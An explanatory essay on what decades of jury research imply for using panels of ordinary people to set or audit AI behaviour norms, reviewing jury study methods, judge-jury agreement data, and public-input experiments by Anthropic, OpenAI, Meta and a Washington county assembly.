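# What jury research implies for using panels of ordinary people to set AI values

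## What is a lay panel, what could it decide about an AI, and how have juries been studied?

A lay panel is a group of members of the general public, rather than experts, who together judge or recommend something. The best-known kind is the trial jury. In *Jury Decision Making*, Bornstein and Greene (2011) describe jurors as people without legal training who hear evidence, make sense of conflicting facts and apply legal rules to reach a verdict on which all of them, or sometimes just most, agree. In a 2012 book with the same title, Dennis Devine puts the number of jury trials in the United States at about 154,000 a year, with more than 1.5 million jurors. Australia, Canada and England also have all-lay juries, while France, Germany and Japan seat lay people beside judges.

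AI developers and governments have recently begun to ask members of the public how AI systems should behave. Psychologists have studied juries since the 1950s, and their work is the largest body of evidence on how small groups of ordinary people reason, argue and err when making serious decisions.

### Written norms and trained behaviour

A behaviour norm is a statement of what an AI system should or should not do in some kind of situation, and a model specification is the document that sets out a developer's norms. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override (the model must not help build a bomb), from defaults, which a user can override (the model avoids insults unless someone asks for a roast). Short worked examples show where a line falls. The text affects the model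 mainly through training. In outline, the model answers many prompts, people or other AI systems grade the answers against the norms, and training makes answers like the well-graded ones more likely. OpenAI says the model's behaviour does not fully match the text because training lags behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach contrary behaviour and cannot cover every situation, and because a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to wrong ones elsewhere.

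### Tasks for a panel

Because a system's behaviour can differ from its written norms, a developer could give a panel two different jobs. Specifying means deciding what the norms should be, and auditing means judging whether the system's behaviour meets them. Specifying covers several tasks, which one of OpenAI's worked examples helps to separate. In it, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply supplies the plan, while the violating reply insists on going through the ethical questions first.

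A panel that states values would say what matters in such a case, perhaps an adult's freedom to run a lawful business or the health of future smokers, and which should weigh more. A panel that drafts rules would have to write a sentence the developer could train on, such as "do not ask users to justify a lawful business", and foresee the cases it would wrongly cover. A panel that ranks responses would read the two replies and put the better one first, without having to explain why. A panel that audits would take the rule as given, read a sample of the model's real replies and say which ones break it.

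Auditing is the task closest to what a trial jury does, because jurors are given a rule and decide whether someone's conduct fits it. Jurors do not write the law, so jury research is less useful for understanding how a panel would state values. Citizens' panels on public policy are a closer precedent for that task.

Advocates of such policy panels say they can make many kinds of decision. The AI & Democracy Foundation, which advises AI companies and governments on public deliberation, lists yes-or-no decisions, choices among options, budgets and open-ended recommendations in its *Frequently asked questions*. It wants panels to focus on questions of value and leave experts to judge matters such as what an intervention will cause. The foundation concedes that nobody can fully separate the two. Norms for AI behaviour are a good example, because whether a refusal rule protects anyone depends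 partly on what users do after the AI refuses.

### Kinds of lay panel

Lay panels differ in how organisers pick members, how long the members meet, whether the group must give a single answer, and whether it has a facilitator, a person or program that runs the discussion without being a member.

In a mock jury, research participants hear a simulated trial and deliberate as a jury would. A citizens' jury or assembly is a randomly selected panel that hears evidence, deliberates with a facilitator and makes policy recommendations; assemblies are usually larger. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a random sample before and after moderated small-group discussion, and participants don't have to reach a group verdict. Online opinion exercises gather votes or comments from people who mostly don't talk to one another. AI developers have run some of their experiments with public input this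 way.

The size and length of citizens' juries are the best documented. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation with nearly fifty years' experience of running them, recommends 15 to 24 people and typically holds juries for three to six days. OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends at least four full days in person. Citizens' juries and similar panels among the OECD's collected cases averaged 4.1 days over five weeks.

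| Panel | Selection | Length | Who runs the discussion | Single group decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | Summons to eligible citizens; judge and lawyers may dismiss some | The trial, then deliberation with no fixed limit | A foreperson, who is one of the jurors | Yes, unanimous or by a large majority |
| Mock jury | Students or local volunteers, occasionally people on jury duty | Typically 30 minutes of deliberation | A foreperson or nobody | Usually, where the group deliberates at all |
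| Citizens' jury or assembly | Random, balanced to resemble the population | Several days, often over some weeks | Trained facilitators | Yes, as joint recommendations |
| Deliberative Poll | Random sample | Commonly a weekend | Trained moderators | No, only individual survey answers |
| Online opinion exercise | Open invitation or a paid survey sample | Often minutes | Usually nobody | No, software adds up individual responses |

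Anyone applying jury findings to AI panels has to allow for these differences. In a jury room, only the other jurors can restrain a talkative one, whereas the Jefferson Center trains its moderators to keep any member from dominating. Jurors must also agree or fail to reach a verdict, which puts pressure on dissenters that participants in a Deliberative Poll do not face.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

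Between-panel reliability is how often a second panel, drawn and run in the same way, would give the same answer. Courts do not measure it, because each trial has one jury. The philosopher Lewis Ross observes in *Mock Juries, Real Trials* (2024) that any given jury may decide a case differently from most other juries, and that the legal system accepts this as routine. This is harder to defend when a panel sets a norm for an AI's behaviour, because a norm that another twenty people would not have chosen applies to every user of the model, rather than to a single case.

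A panel can also be reliable in the sense that its answers are accurate when judged against an outside standard. A later test can show whether a radiologist was right about a tumour, but trials seldom have such a standard. MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, remarks that if society had an independent way to find out the facts, it would probably not hold trials to settle them. Researchers instead compare juries with judges, check whether jurors understood their instructions, or ask whether verdicts follow the evidence and ignore what the law excludes. Bornstein and Greene warn against relying too much on comprehension, because jurors may understand the instructions and still decide badly, or misunderstand them and decide well.

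The remaining sense is robustness, which means the result does not depend on features of the procedure that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, who speaks first, or whether members vote by a show of hands. Researchers can test robustness without knowing the right answer by putting the same question to comparable panels under two procedures and checking whether the results differ.

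Panels can easily be consistent without being correct. For example, ten panels might all misread a rule in the same way and reach the same wrong decision.

### How researchers have studied juries

Systematic jury research began in 1953 with the Chicago Jury Project, a University of Chicago programme funded by the Ford Foundation. According to the review article *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), researchers taped the deliberations of several federal juries in 1955. Intense protest followed, and the federal government and most states barred access to the jury room. The researchers turned to indirect methods, and their successors have mostly had to do the same.

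One arm of the project studied real trials. According to *The Hung Jury*, judges filled in questionnaires on 3,576 jury trials, describing the case, the jury's verdict and the verdict they would have reached themselves. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who led this work, also had jurors from 225 trials interviewed to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first ballot. The project's other arm ran experiments with mock juries.

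Research then lapsed until the early 1970s, when the US Supreme Court allowed juries of fewer than twelve and non-unanimous verdicts. Psychologists wanted to know whether either change made a difference. In 1973 James Davis gave them a tool called the social decision scheme, a table of probabilities linking members' initial preferences to the group's final decision. For example, the table could give the chances that a jury that starts out eight to four for conviction will convict, acquit or fail to agree.

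Devine and colleagues found 206 separate studies of deliberating juries published by the end of 1999. Of these, 136 used mock juries and 70 used real ones. Among the studies of real juries, 40 analysed court archives, 14 relied on surveys or interviews with former jurors, 13 were field studies or experiments, and three combined methods. Mock juries typically had 30 minutes to reach a verdict, though some had as little as one minute and others had no limit. Only 34 of the 206 studies examined features of the deliberation itself, such as the initial split of opinion or the pattern of participation, so there is less evidence on how discussion affects a group than the total suggests.

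Devine's book counts about 1,500 published jury studies by the end of 2011, far more than the 2001 review did, mostly because it includes experiments on individual jurors who never meet as a group. Devine also suggests that as many as half of all the studies researchers ran may be unpublished. The mix of methods barely changed. At least two thirds of the 1,500 are mock-jury or mock-juror experiments, and about half of the rest are analyses of archives.

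Court archives offer many real verdicts, but they contain only the details that courts happened to record, and cases differ in ways the records don't show. For example, Devine and colleagues found that juries tend to award more damages against companies than against individuals. MacCoun argues that wealth is apparently not the cause of the difference in compensatory awards, since companies also differ from individuals in other ways that correlate with wealth.

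Interviews and surveys get nearer to the deliberation, but they rely on jurors' memories. Jurors forget, and some give the answer that sounds respectable. Field experiments avoid both problems by randomly assigning real juries to different procedures, and Devine's book rates them above every other design. They are rare because a court has to cooperate. In 1995, the Arizona Supreme Court allowed jurors to discuss the evidence during the trial and let researchers randomly assign which juries could do so, to measure the effects of the practice.

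In mock jury studies, researchers can vary one feature of the case or procedure while keeping the rest fixed, and they can film throughout. They can also have many juries decide the same case, which never happens in ordinary trials, so most of the direct evidence on how consistently different panels decide has to come from simulation.

The closest thing to an exception is the shadow jury, a mock jury that sits in court and watches a real trial. Ross describes an Oxford study of thirty trials from the early 1970s, an Illinois study of twelve cases with two shadow juries at each, and a more recent study in Korea. Shadow jurors see real witnesses and a defendant who may go to prison, but they know their verdict isn't binding. With only one or two shadow juries per trial, these studies show little about how much juries would vary on the same case.

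A British dispute shows how much findings about jurors can depend on the method used. The UCL Jury Project surveyed real jurors after trials in England and Wales and reported that hardly any believed common myths about rape, such as false ideas about how a genuine victim behaves. A systematic review of mock-jury research, on which the Scottish Government relied, reported overwhelming evidence that jurors do believe them. Ross examined the studies behind the review's claim. Of the 28 that tested for a link between belief in the myths and reluctance to convict, 25 found one, but participants deliberated in only two of the 28. The Scottish Government also funded a more realistic experiment, in which mock jurors watched an hour-long filmed trial and deliberated in groups. Some voiced the myths, but other jurors very often challenged them, and questionnaires answered alone would have detected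 the belief without recording those challenges.

### Do mock juries behave like real ones?

MacCoun separates three ways in which a mock jury can be unrealistic: the trial materials, the people, and the absence of consequences.

Researchers have paid the most attention to who serves as mock jurors, because so many experiments recruit students. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) reviewed 26 studies that compared students with other adults. Only five found an overall difference in verdicts, and in those, students tended to be more lenient toward criminal defendants and more generous to civil plaintiffs. In 24 of the 26 studies, the other factors that experimenters varied affected both groups in much the same way. A later analysis by Bornstein and colleagues, cited in *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, also found negligible differences.

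That is reassuring about individual verdicts but less so about groups, because people who start with similar opinions may still deliberate differently. In one experiment that Bornstein mentions, juries of students and juries of local residents convicted equally often when they reached a verdict, but the student juries were less likely to deadlock.

Whether people volunteered may matter more than their age or education. Cheryl Thomas, who led the UCL surveys, found that 87 per cent of real jurors would rather not have been called to serve. Everyone on a mock jury, by contrast, has chosen to be there. Ross answers that researchers can recruit from people already summoned for jury duty, as the Illinois and Korean studies did. Organisers of AI panels have no such pool. They can invite people at random but cannot compel them to come, which is why the better-funded policy panels offer pay and childcare.

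Bornstein found little sign that it matters whether participants read a trial summary or watch a video, and that simulations had become less realistic over the years. MacCoun concludes that making materials and recruitment more realistic helps to market research more than it improves validity. Diamond (1997) is more cautious, arguing in *Illuminations and Shadows Jury Simulations* that realistic features improve both the quality and the persuasiveness of results, but that researchers lack the theory and data to tell when the expensive ones are crucial.

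Leaving out deliberation is a more serious shortcut than using a written transcript, and it remains common. *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims* (2025), a systematic review, found no study in its field that required jurors to deliberate. Such experiments can show what opinions people would bring to a panel, but not what the panel would decide after discussing the case.

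The evidence on whether real consequences change jurors' decisions is old and contradictory. A few experiments compared ordinary mock jurors with participants who had been led to believe they were deciding a real case. Depending on the study, the mock jurors were more lenient, less lenient or no different. As of 2005, nobody had run a new test since 1986. MacCoun reviewed several psychological theories of how pressure and accountability affect judgment and found none that clearly predicts a difference in kind between real and mock jurors, though he says the size of particular effects could well differ.

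Research on leniency supports him. In mock juries, a faction that favours acquittal prevails more often than an equally large faction that favours conviction, a pattern known as the leniency asymmetry. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) found the reverse in 79 criminal trials in Indiana, where 75 per cent of the juries without a two-thirds majority on the first vote went on to convict. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, suspected that the coding of such field data was hiding the effect. When they corrected the coding in three field studies, the asymmetry reappeared, though it was weaker than in mock juries.

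Kerr and MacCoun think the evidence in the cases can plausibly explain the gap. Experimenters tend to write trials that could go either way, whereas the evidence in real trials more often heavily favours one side, so discussion is less likely to change the outcome. If they are right, mock juries are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Similarly, a developer who tested a panel only on the most contentious prompts would probably overestimate how much discussion sways the panel on ordinary ones.

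## What happened when AI developers asked the public for rules?

Developers who ask the public how an AI should behave have mostly collected votes or rankings from people working alone. Anthropic did this in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025, each with about 1,000 people, and in both cases researchers turned the answers into rules. Meta and one American county had people talk to each other first, but Meta's participants did not have to agree on anything, and the county asked its residents about the local government's use of AI, not how a model should behave.

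### How 1,002 Americans voted on a constitution

Collective Constitutional AI was a joint experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. It used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. In this method, an AI picks which of two answers better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Because the principles are ordinary sentences, a developer can use ones written by other people without changing the rest of the training.

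*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company could not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample for it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. Courts have roughly the opposite concern when selecting jurors, since they worry about people who already know too much about the case.

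Participants then used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They read in the instructions that the result would be rules for training an AI chatbot. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They did not discuss the statements with one another. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

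The researchers seeded the site with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, to show what a usable statement looked like. They doubt that these affected the result much, because the pool grew to 275 statements and mainly the first few voters would have seen the early ones. They are probably right about the votes, but people who read the examples first may have imitated their style or subject.

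### From statements to principles

The researchers edited the public's statements heavily before using them for training. They removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements, about a quarter of the number submitted. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users," for example. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything. This was a technical judgement, but it also removed from the vote a question that people might well have disagreed on.

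To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants into clusters of people who tended to vote alike, and found two. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for group B:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

If 95 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.475, even if group A is much larger. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64.

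The researchers worked down from the top score until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed on a text of similar length and density. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3 per cent of each group, or about 85 per cent of each if both groups liked it equally. English courts require a similar level of agreement when they accept a majority verdict of ten jurors to two, but their threshold reflects a view about how much agreement a conviction needs, while the one in this experiment came from the length of a company document. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point and mention alternatives, such as keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight in training.

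Three people then independently merged statements that made the same point, settling their differences by consensus. The team reworded the results as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became the instruction to choose the most respectful response.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 principles that came out of this, alongside the 58 in the company's own constitution. Some of the public's principles are specific enough to guide a choice, such as one that favours asking for clarification when a question is unclear. Others barely distinguish one answer from another, because they favour the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile", or that has "the most good qualities". Anthropic's list has vague entries too, including one that prefers the "more ethical and moral" response. Some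 of the public's principles also conflict. One favours a response that goes along with the conversation "without filter", while another favours the response least likely to harm anyone. The participants had stated values rather than drafted rules. Nobody asked them which of these principles should take priority, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

About half of the concepts in the public's list and Anthropic's list overlap. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Anthropic's list has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer cultures, and the public's list, which Americans wrote, has no close counterpart to them. Anthropic's list also has about fifteen principles on whether an AI threatens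 humanity or has its own desires and goals. The public's list has only a few of these, including one about choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

### How much did people really agree?

The votes showed little polarisation. Huang and colleagues measured it as one minus the gap between the share who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median statement scored 0.25. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI development could bridge partisan divides.

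The result is weaker evidence of common ground than it looks. Few people would vote against an AI that is honest or respectful, and Huang and colleagues note that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. The selection rule also filtered out disagreement. The researchers' starting statements included two on issues that divide Americans: that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and that it should protect free speech even when faced with offensive content. Neither is among the final 75 principles. A developer that keeps only what both groups like will get little guidance on the questions where they differ, which are the ones where it most needs an outside view.

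*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different objection, that the process is a kind of majority rule in which the chosen principles govern the model even when its user disagrees with them. The cut-off was much stricter than a bare majority, and it kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But a principle could still pass even if 15 per cent of each group withheld their agreement, and those people would get the same model as everyone else.

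### What the principles did to the model

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and a standard model on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and number of training steps the same. The two scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent).

The public model showed less social bias than the standard one on all nine dimensions tested, which included age, religion and nationality. The test measures whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a passage doesn't give enough information to answer a question. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues think the public's principle about accessibility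 may explain it.

On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the standard model. This is surprising, since a cross-section of Americans had chosen the public model's principles, but they had asked for impartiality, which probably made the model decline more often to give an opinion. People evidently want an AI to say something different about politics from what they would say themselves. On contested matters of fact, the standard model was the one that declined more often. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it refused to answer, while the public model explained at length why scientists believe the landing was real.

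People who chatted with the models and compared their responses had no significant preference on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher than the model based on the public's rules, which means it would win about 53 comparisons out of 100. That difference was only just statistically significant. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on harmlessness, which is fair for practical purposes.

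These results show that changing a model's principles can change its behaviour, but they are less informative about whether the public's values caused the change. The researchers removed repetition from the public's list, but Anthropic's list uses the word "harmless" six times, which might explain some of the difference in harmlessness. The researchers also didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They sampled the public only once, so we don't know how consistent the results would be across panels.

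### What Anthropic kept

CIP called the experiment a success and hoped that developers would build similar processes into their main models. But according to its paper *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic added only one principle from the project to the constitution for the models it released in March 2024. The principle tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023, before the public voted. Anthropic credits the addition with reducing stereotype bias, so it seems to have picked the principle with the clearest measured benefit. That is a sensible way to handle suggestions, but it leaves the company to decide which of the public's wishes to follow.

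In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long constitution that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules, because Anthropic had come to believe that models generalise better when they understand why it wants a certain behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen of these reviewers, including two Catholic clergy. Anthropic said when it announced the document that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and that it would probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. The announcement does not mention a vote or panel of the general public.

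The change of format makes the 2023 experiment harder to repeat. Developers can easily add a sentence from the public to a list of standalone principles, but a document that consists largely of connected argument is harder to assemble from popular statements. A panel that wanted to influence such a document would have to engage with its reasons.

Anthropic has since consulted far more people, but on a broader subject. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. The participants were users who accepted an invitation, and the questions covered their hopes and fears and how they use AI. *Societal Impacts*, the web page of the Anthropic team that studies Claude's effects on people, says that the team uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. But an answer about wanting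 more free time doesn't help a developer decide what the model should do when a user asks for something dangerous.

### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

OpenAI first paid outside teams to experiment with public input through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reports that these teams ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who took part, and difficulty combining views on polarising issues. By February 2025, OpenAI was also running its own pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

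OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an attempt to turn public feedback into changes to the Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

Participants each reviewed between five and twenty prompts that OpenAI had selected because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Each prompt came with four responses, three that OpenAI had generated to cover a range of realistic views and one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored a set of ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. They did this individually, without group discussion, and didn't read the Model Spec or write rules for it.

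OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech, namely political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

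The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, random guessing would score 50 per cent. A more useful comparison would be how often two participants agreed with each other, because no single document can match everyone when people disagree. OpenAI had also previously trained the ranker on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the ranker's training on what people tend to like, and so may not be evidence that they would endorse the text.

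Asking people to rank responses, rather than to propose principles, lets them see what a rule would mean in practice. The Polis exercise lacked this, and Huang and colleagues list examples of model behaviour among the improvements they would make. But somebody else then has to work out the rule behind the rankings. Suppose a participant ranks first a response that tells a rude joke about a politician. They might believe that satire deserves protection, or that an AI should do what it's told, or they might just find the joke funny. These reasons would lead to quite different rules for the next case.

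### From rankings to changes in the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of inferring rules from the data. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements between participants and the ranker and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then applied each changed text, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address the idea behind each change.

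The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a person cannot read everything as the number of participants grows. The automated proposals, meanwhile, depend on how one model interprets the Spec, so a different model might produce different changes from the same public input.

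OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It sorted them into clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec already intended but expressed badly, and changes of principle, where they wanted something different. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. Reviewers also considered the company's safety policy, practical limits on deployment, and risks that someone judging one conversation at a time would not see.

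OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It noted that participants ranking responses to a single prompt had no reason to consider dangers such as large-scale, targeted political persuasion. It also pointed out that they had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally reliant on the model.

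These concerns are reasonable, and a developer should not adopt a rule just because it is popular. But OpenAI could have presented them to the participants. Someone who ranks an explicit story first might change their mind after hearing about the risk to children, or might conclude that age checks deal with that risk. OpenAI didn't test this, so we can't know from the study whether the public would have disagreed with the company after considering the same facts. OpenAI says that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

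The participants also never confirmed the final proposals. OpenAI says its interpretation may therefore not perfectly match what they meant, and that it would have to go back and ask them to find out. A jury, by contrast, delivers its own verdict, and in many courts the judge can ask each juror whether they agree with it.

Like Anthropic's study, OpenAI's neglected disagreement. It focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left conflicts between participants for future research. OpenAI accepts that some of these conflicts reflect cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone.

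OpenAI's staff still control the Model Spec. In its March 2026 account of how it writes the Spec, the company says that anyone who works there can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. It also says that it continues to invest in collective alignment and that public feedback of various kinds, including published criticism, has led to many changes since 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Tracing a participant's influence through a reorganisation like this is harder than checking whether one rule survived.

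*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. This is about right for Anthropic's constitution, since one principle out of 75 was included in a released model's constitution. It is a little harsh on OpenAI, which revised its document in response to what people told it, but both companies kept the power to choose which results to use.

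### Exercises in which people talked to each other

Meta has used a format closer to deliberation. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a Community Forum about AI chatbots, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In this online Deliberative Poll, participants read background material, put questions to experts and held discussions with an automated moderator. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations, or behave in a human-like way, as long as it informed the user.

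The Stanford lab later ran a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a purchase. Meta took part again, this time with companies including Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, and the participants came from India and the United States. Involving several companies makes sense when they face the same questions, and it makes any one firm less likely to frame the issues to suit its own product.

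The condition about informing users makes the Deliberative Poll's result more useful to a developer than a yes or no, because it describes when people would accept a behaviour. Still, the result is a set of percentages. Staff would have to decide whether informing someone means a line in the terms of service, a notice at the start of each conversation, or a reminder whenever the chatbot uses something it has remembered. The participants never had to agree on a wording, and the companies were free to ignore what they said.

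Snohomish County, in Washington State, came closer to asking for a joint decision. Some local governments in the state had been using AI without clear policies, and the county invited residents to help decide how its own government should use it. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a November 2026 public discussion of the results, says that 40 randomly selected residents deliberated over three weekends. They considered bias, transparency and accuracy, the environmental footprint of data centres, and ways AI could make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus".

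The assembly's members worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or at least 25 hours per member, while an OpenAI participant might have finished after five prompts. The residents also decided for themselves which proposals to support, whereas in the Polis experiment the researchers set the cutoff for accepting statements after the voting had ended.

The assembly's subject was different, however. A county can decide whether its staff may use a chatbot to draft letters and whether they must tell residents when they do, but it does not write the chatbot's model specification. Residents also have some idea of what they want from county services, just as members of two citizens' juries on AI in health care could draw on their experience as patients. It is less clear how well people would handle a question with no familiar equivalent, such as how a model should resolve conflicting instructions. The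 assembly is good evidence that a county can get 40 randomly chosen people to work through a complicated AI policy, but it did not test whether they can write norms for a model.

### Comparison with a trial jury

The trial jury combines discussion, a required group decision and binding force, and none of the AI exercises has all three. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reviews projects that collect training data from under-represented groups and finds a similar lack of binding force, since people provide input but have no power to influence the final model.

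These differences affect which jury research applies to each exercise. Findings about how a majority sways a minority, for example, apply much better to 40 residents who have to decide which recommendations to endorse than to 1,002 people voting separately in Polis. For the exercises without discussion, the closest comparison is with experiments on individual mock jurors.

| Exercise | Participants | Did they discuss? | Did the group have to decide? | Was the result binding? |
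|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | Usually 12 | Yes, in private, led by one of the jurors | Yes, unanimously or by a large majority | Yes, subject to the judge's powers and appeal |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | No, they voted on written statements | No, researchers selected statements by a consensus score | No; Anthropic added one principle to Claude 3's constitution |
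| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Yes, in small groups with an automated moderator | No, they answered a survey individually | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No, they ranked responses individually | No, researchers and AI models inferred proposals | No; OpenAI adopted some proposals after internal review |
| Multi-company forum on AI agents | People in India and the United States | Yes, in small groups | No, they answered a survey individually | No |
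| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 40 randomly selected residents | Yes, over three weekends | Yes, they approved 35 joint recommendations | No, the recommendations were advice to the county |

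## Do juries decide well, and what would deciding well mean for values?

Researchers can rarely check a verdict against the truth, so they usually compare juries with judges. Both answer the same question on the same evidence, which makes the comparison fair, though it can't show who was right. A panel that decides how an AI should behave has no obvious counterpart to the judge, because people who agree on all the facts can still want different things from the AI.

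### How often judges and juries agree

In the 1950s, 555 judges filled in Kalven and Zeisel's questionnaires about 3,576 criminal trials. The judge agreed with the jury in 78 per cent of the trials. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19 per cent and harsher in 3 per cent.

Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated part of this work with more than 300 serious criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC, and Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Judges wrote down their own verdict before they heard the jury's. Judge and jury agreed in 75 per cent of trials, close enough to the older figure that chance could explain the difference.

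| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Both columns split hung juries evenly between convictions and acquittals. The results barely changed in almost fifty years, even though juries became more representative of their communities and defendants in serious cases gained a right to a lawyer.

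Local agreement rates varied widely around the average. Judges and juries agreed in 88 per cent of cases in Los Angeles and 89 per cent in Maricopa County, but in only 66 per cent in the Bronx and 64 per cent in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference between jurors, because the courts try different cases. For example, if Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, lawyers there will consider that when deciding which cases to plea-bargain.

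The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical. A judge who ticked "guilty" on a questionnaire might have hesitated if that verdict could have sent someone to prison.

### Why they disagree

Kalven and Zeisel attributed most disagreements between juries and judges to four causes: juries interpreted reasonable doubt differently, weighed the evidence differently, had feelings about the defendant, or disagreed with the law. They thought these causes mattered mainly when the evidence was close. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, describe this as the idea that close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on values outside the law. A juror who feels sorry for a defendant might resolve a real doubt in the defendant's favour, but would probably still convict if the evidence were overwhelming.

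The replication supports the claim about close evidence. Judges and jurors separately rated the strength of the prosecution's case from 1 to 7. When the judge rated it 4, juries convicted about half the time, while judges would have convicted in 65 per cent of cases. At 5, the jury's rate rose to nearly 80 per cent and the judge's to over 90. Eisenberg and colleagues found the gap in these middling cases whether they used the judges' ratings or the jurors'.

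Jurors' confusion explains much less of their disagreement with judges. Judges and juries agreed in 76 per cent of cases where the judge rated the evidence simple, 81 per cent where it was rated moderately complex, and 54 per cent where it was rated highly complex, though there were only 13 cases in that last group. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges and juries react to evidence in much the same way, but that juries need more evidence than judges do before they convict.

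How much proof a juror should require depends on how bad they think convicting an innocent person is compared with acquitting a guilty one. If they think it is R times as bad, they should convict only when the probability of guilt is above R/(R + 1). If they think it is ten times as bad, that threshold is about 91 per cent.

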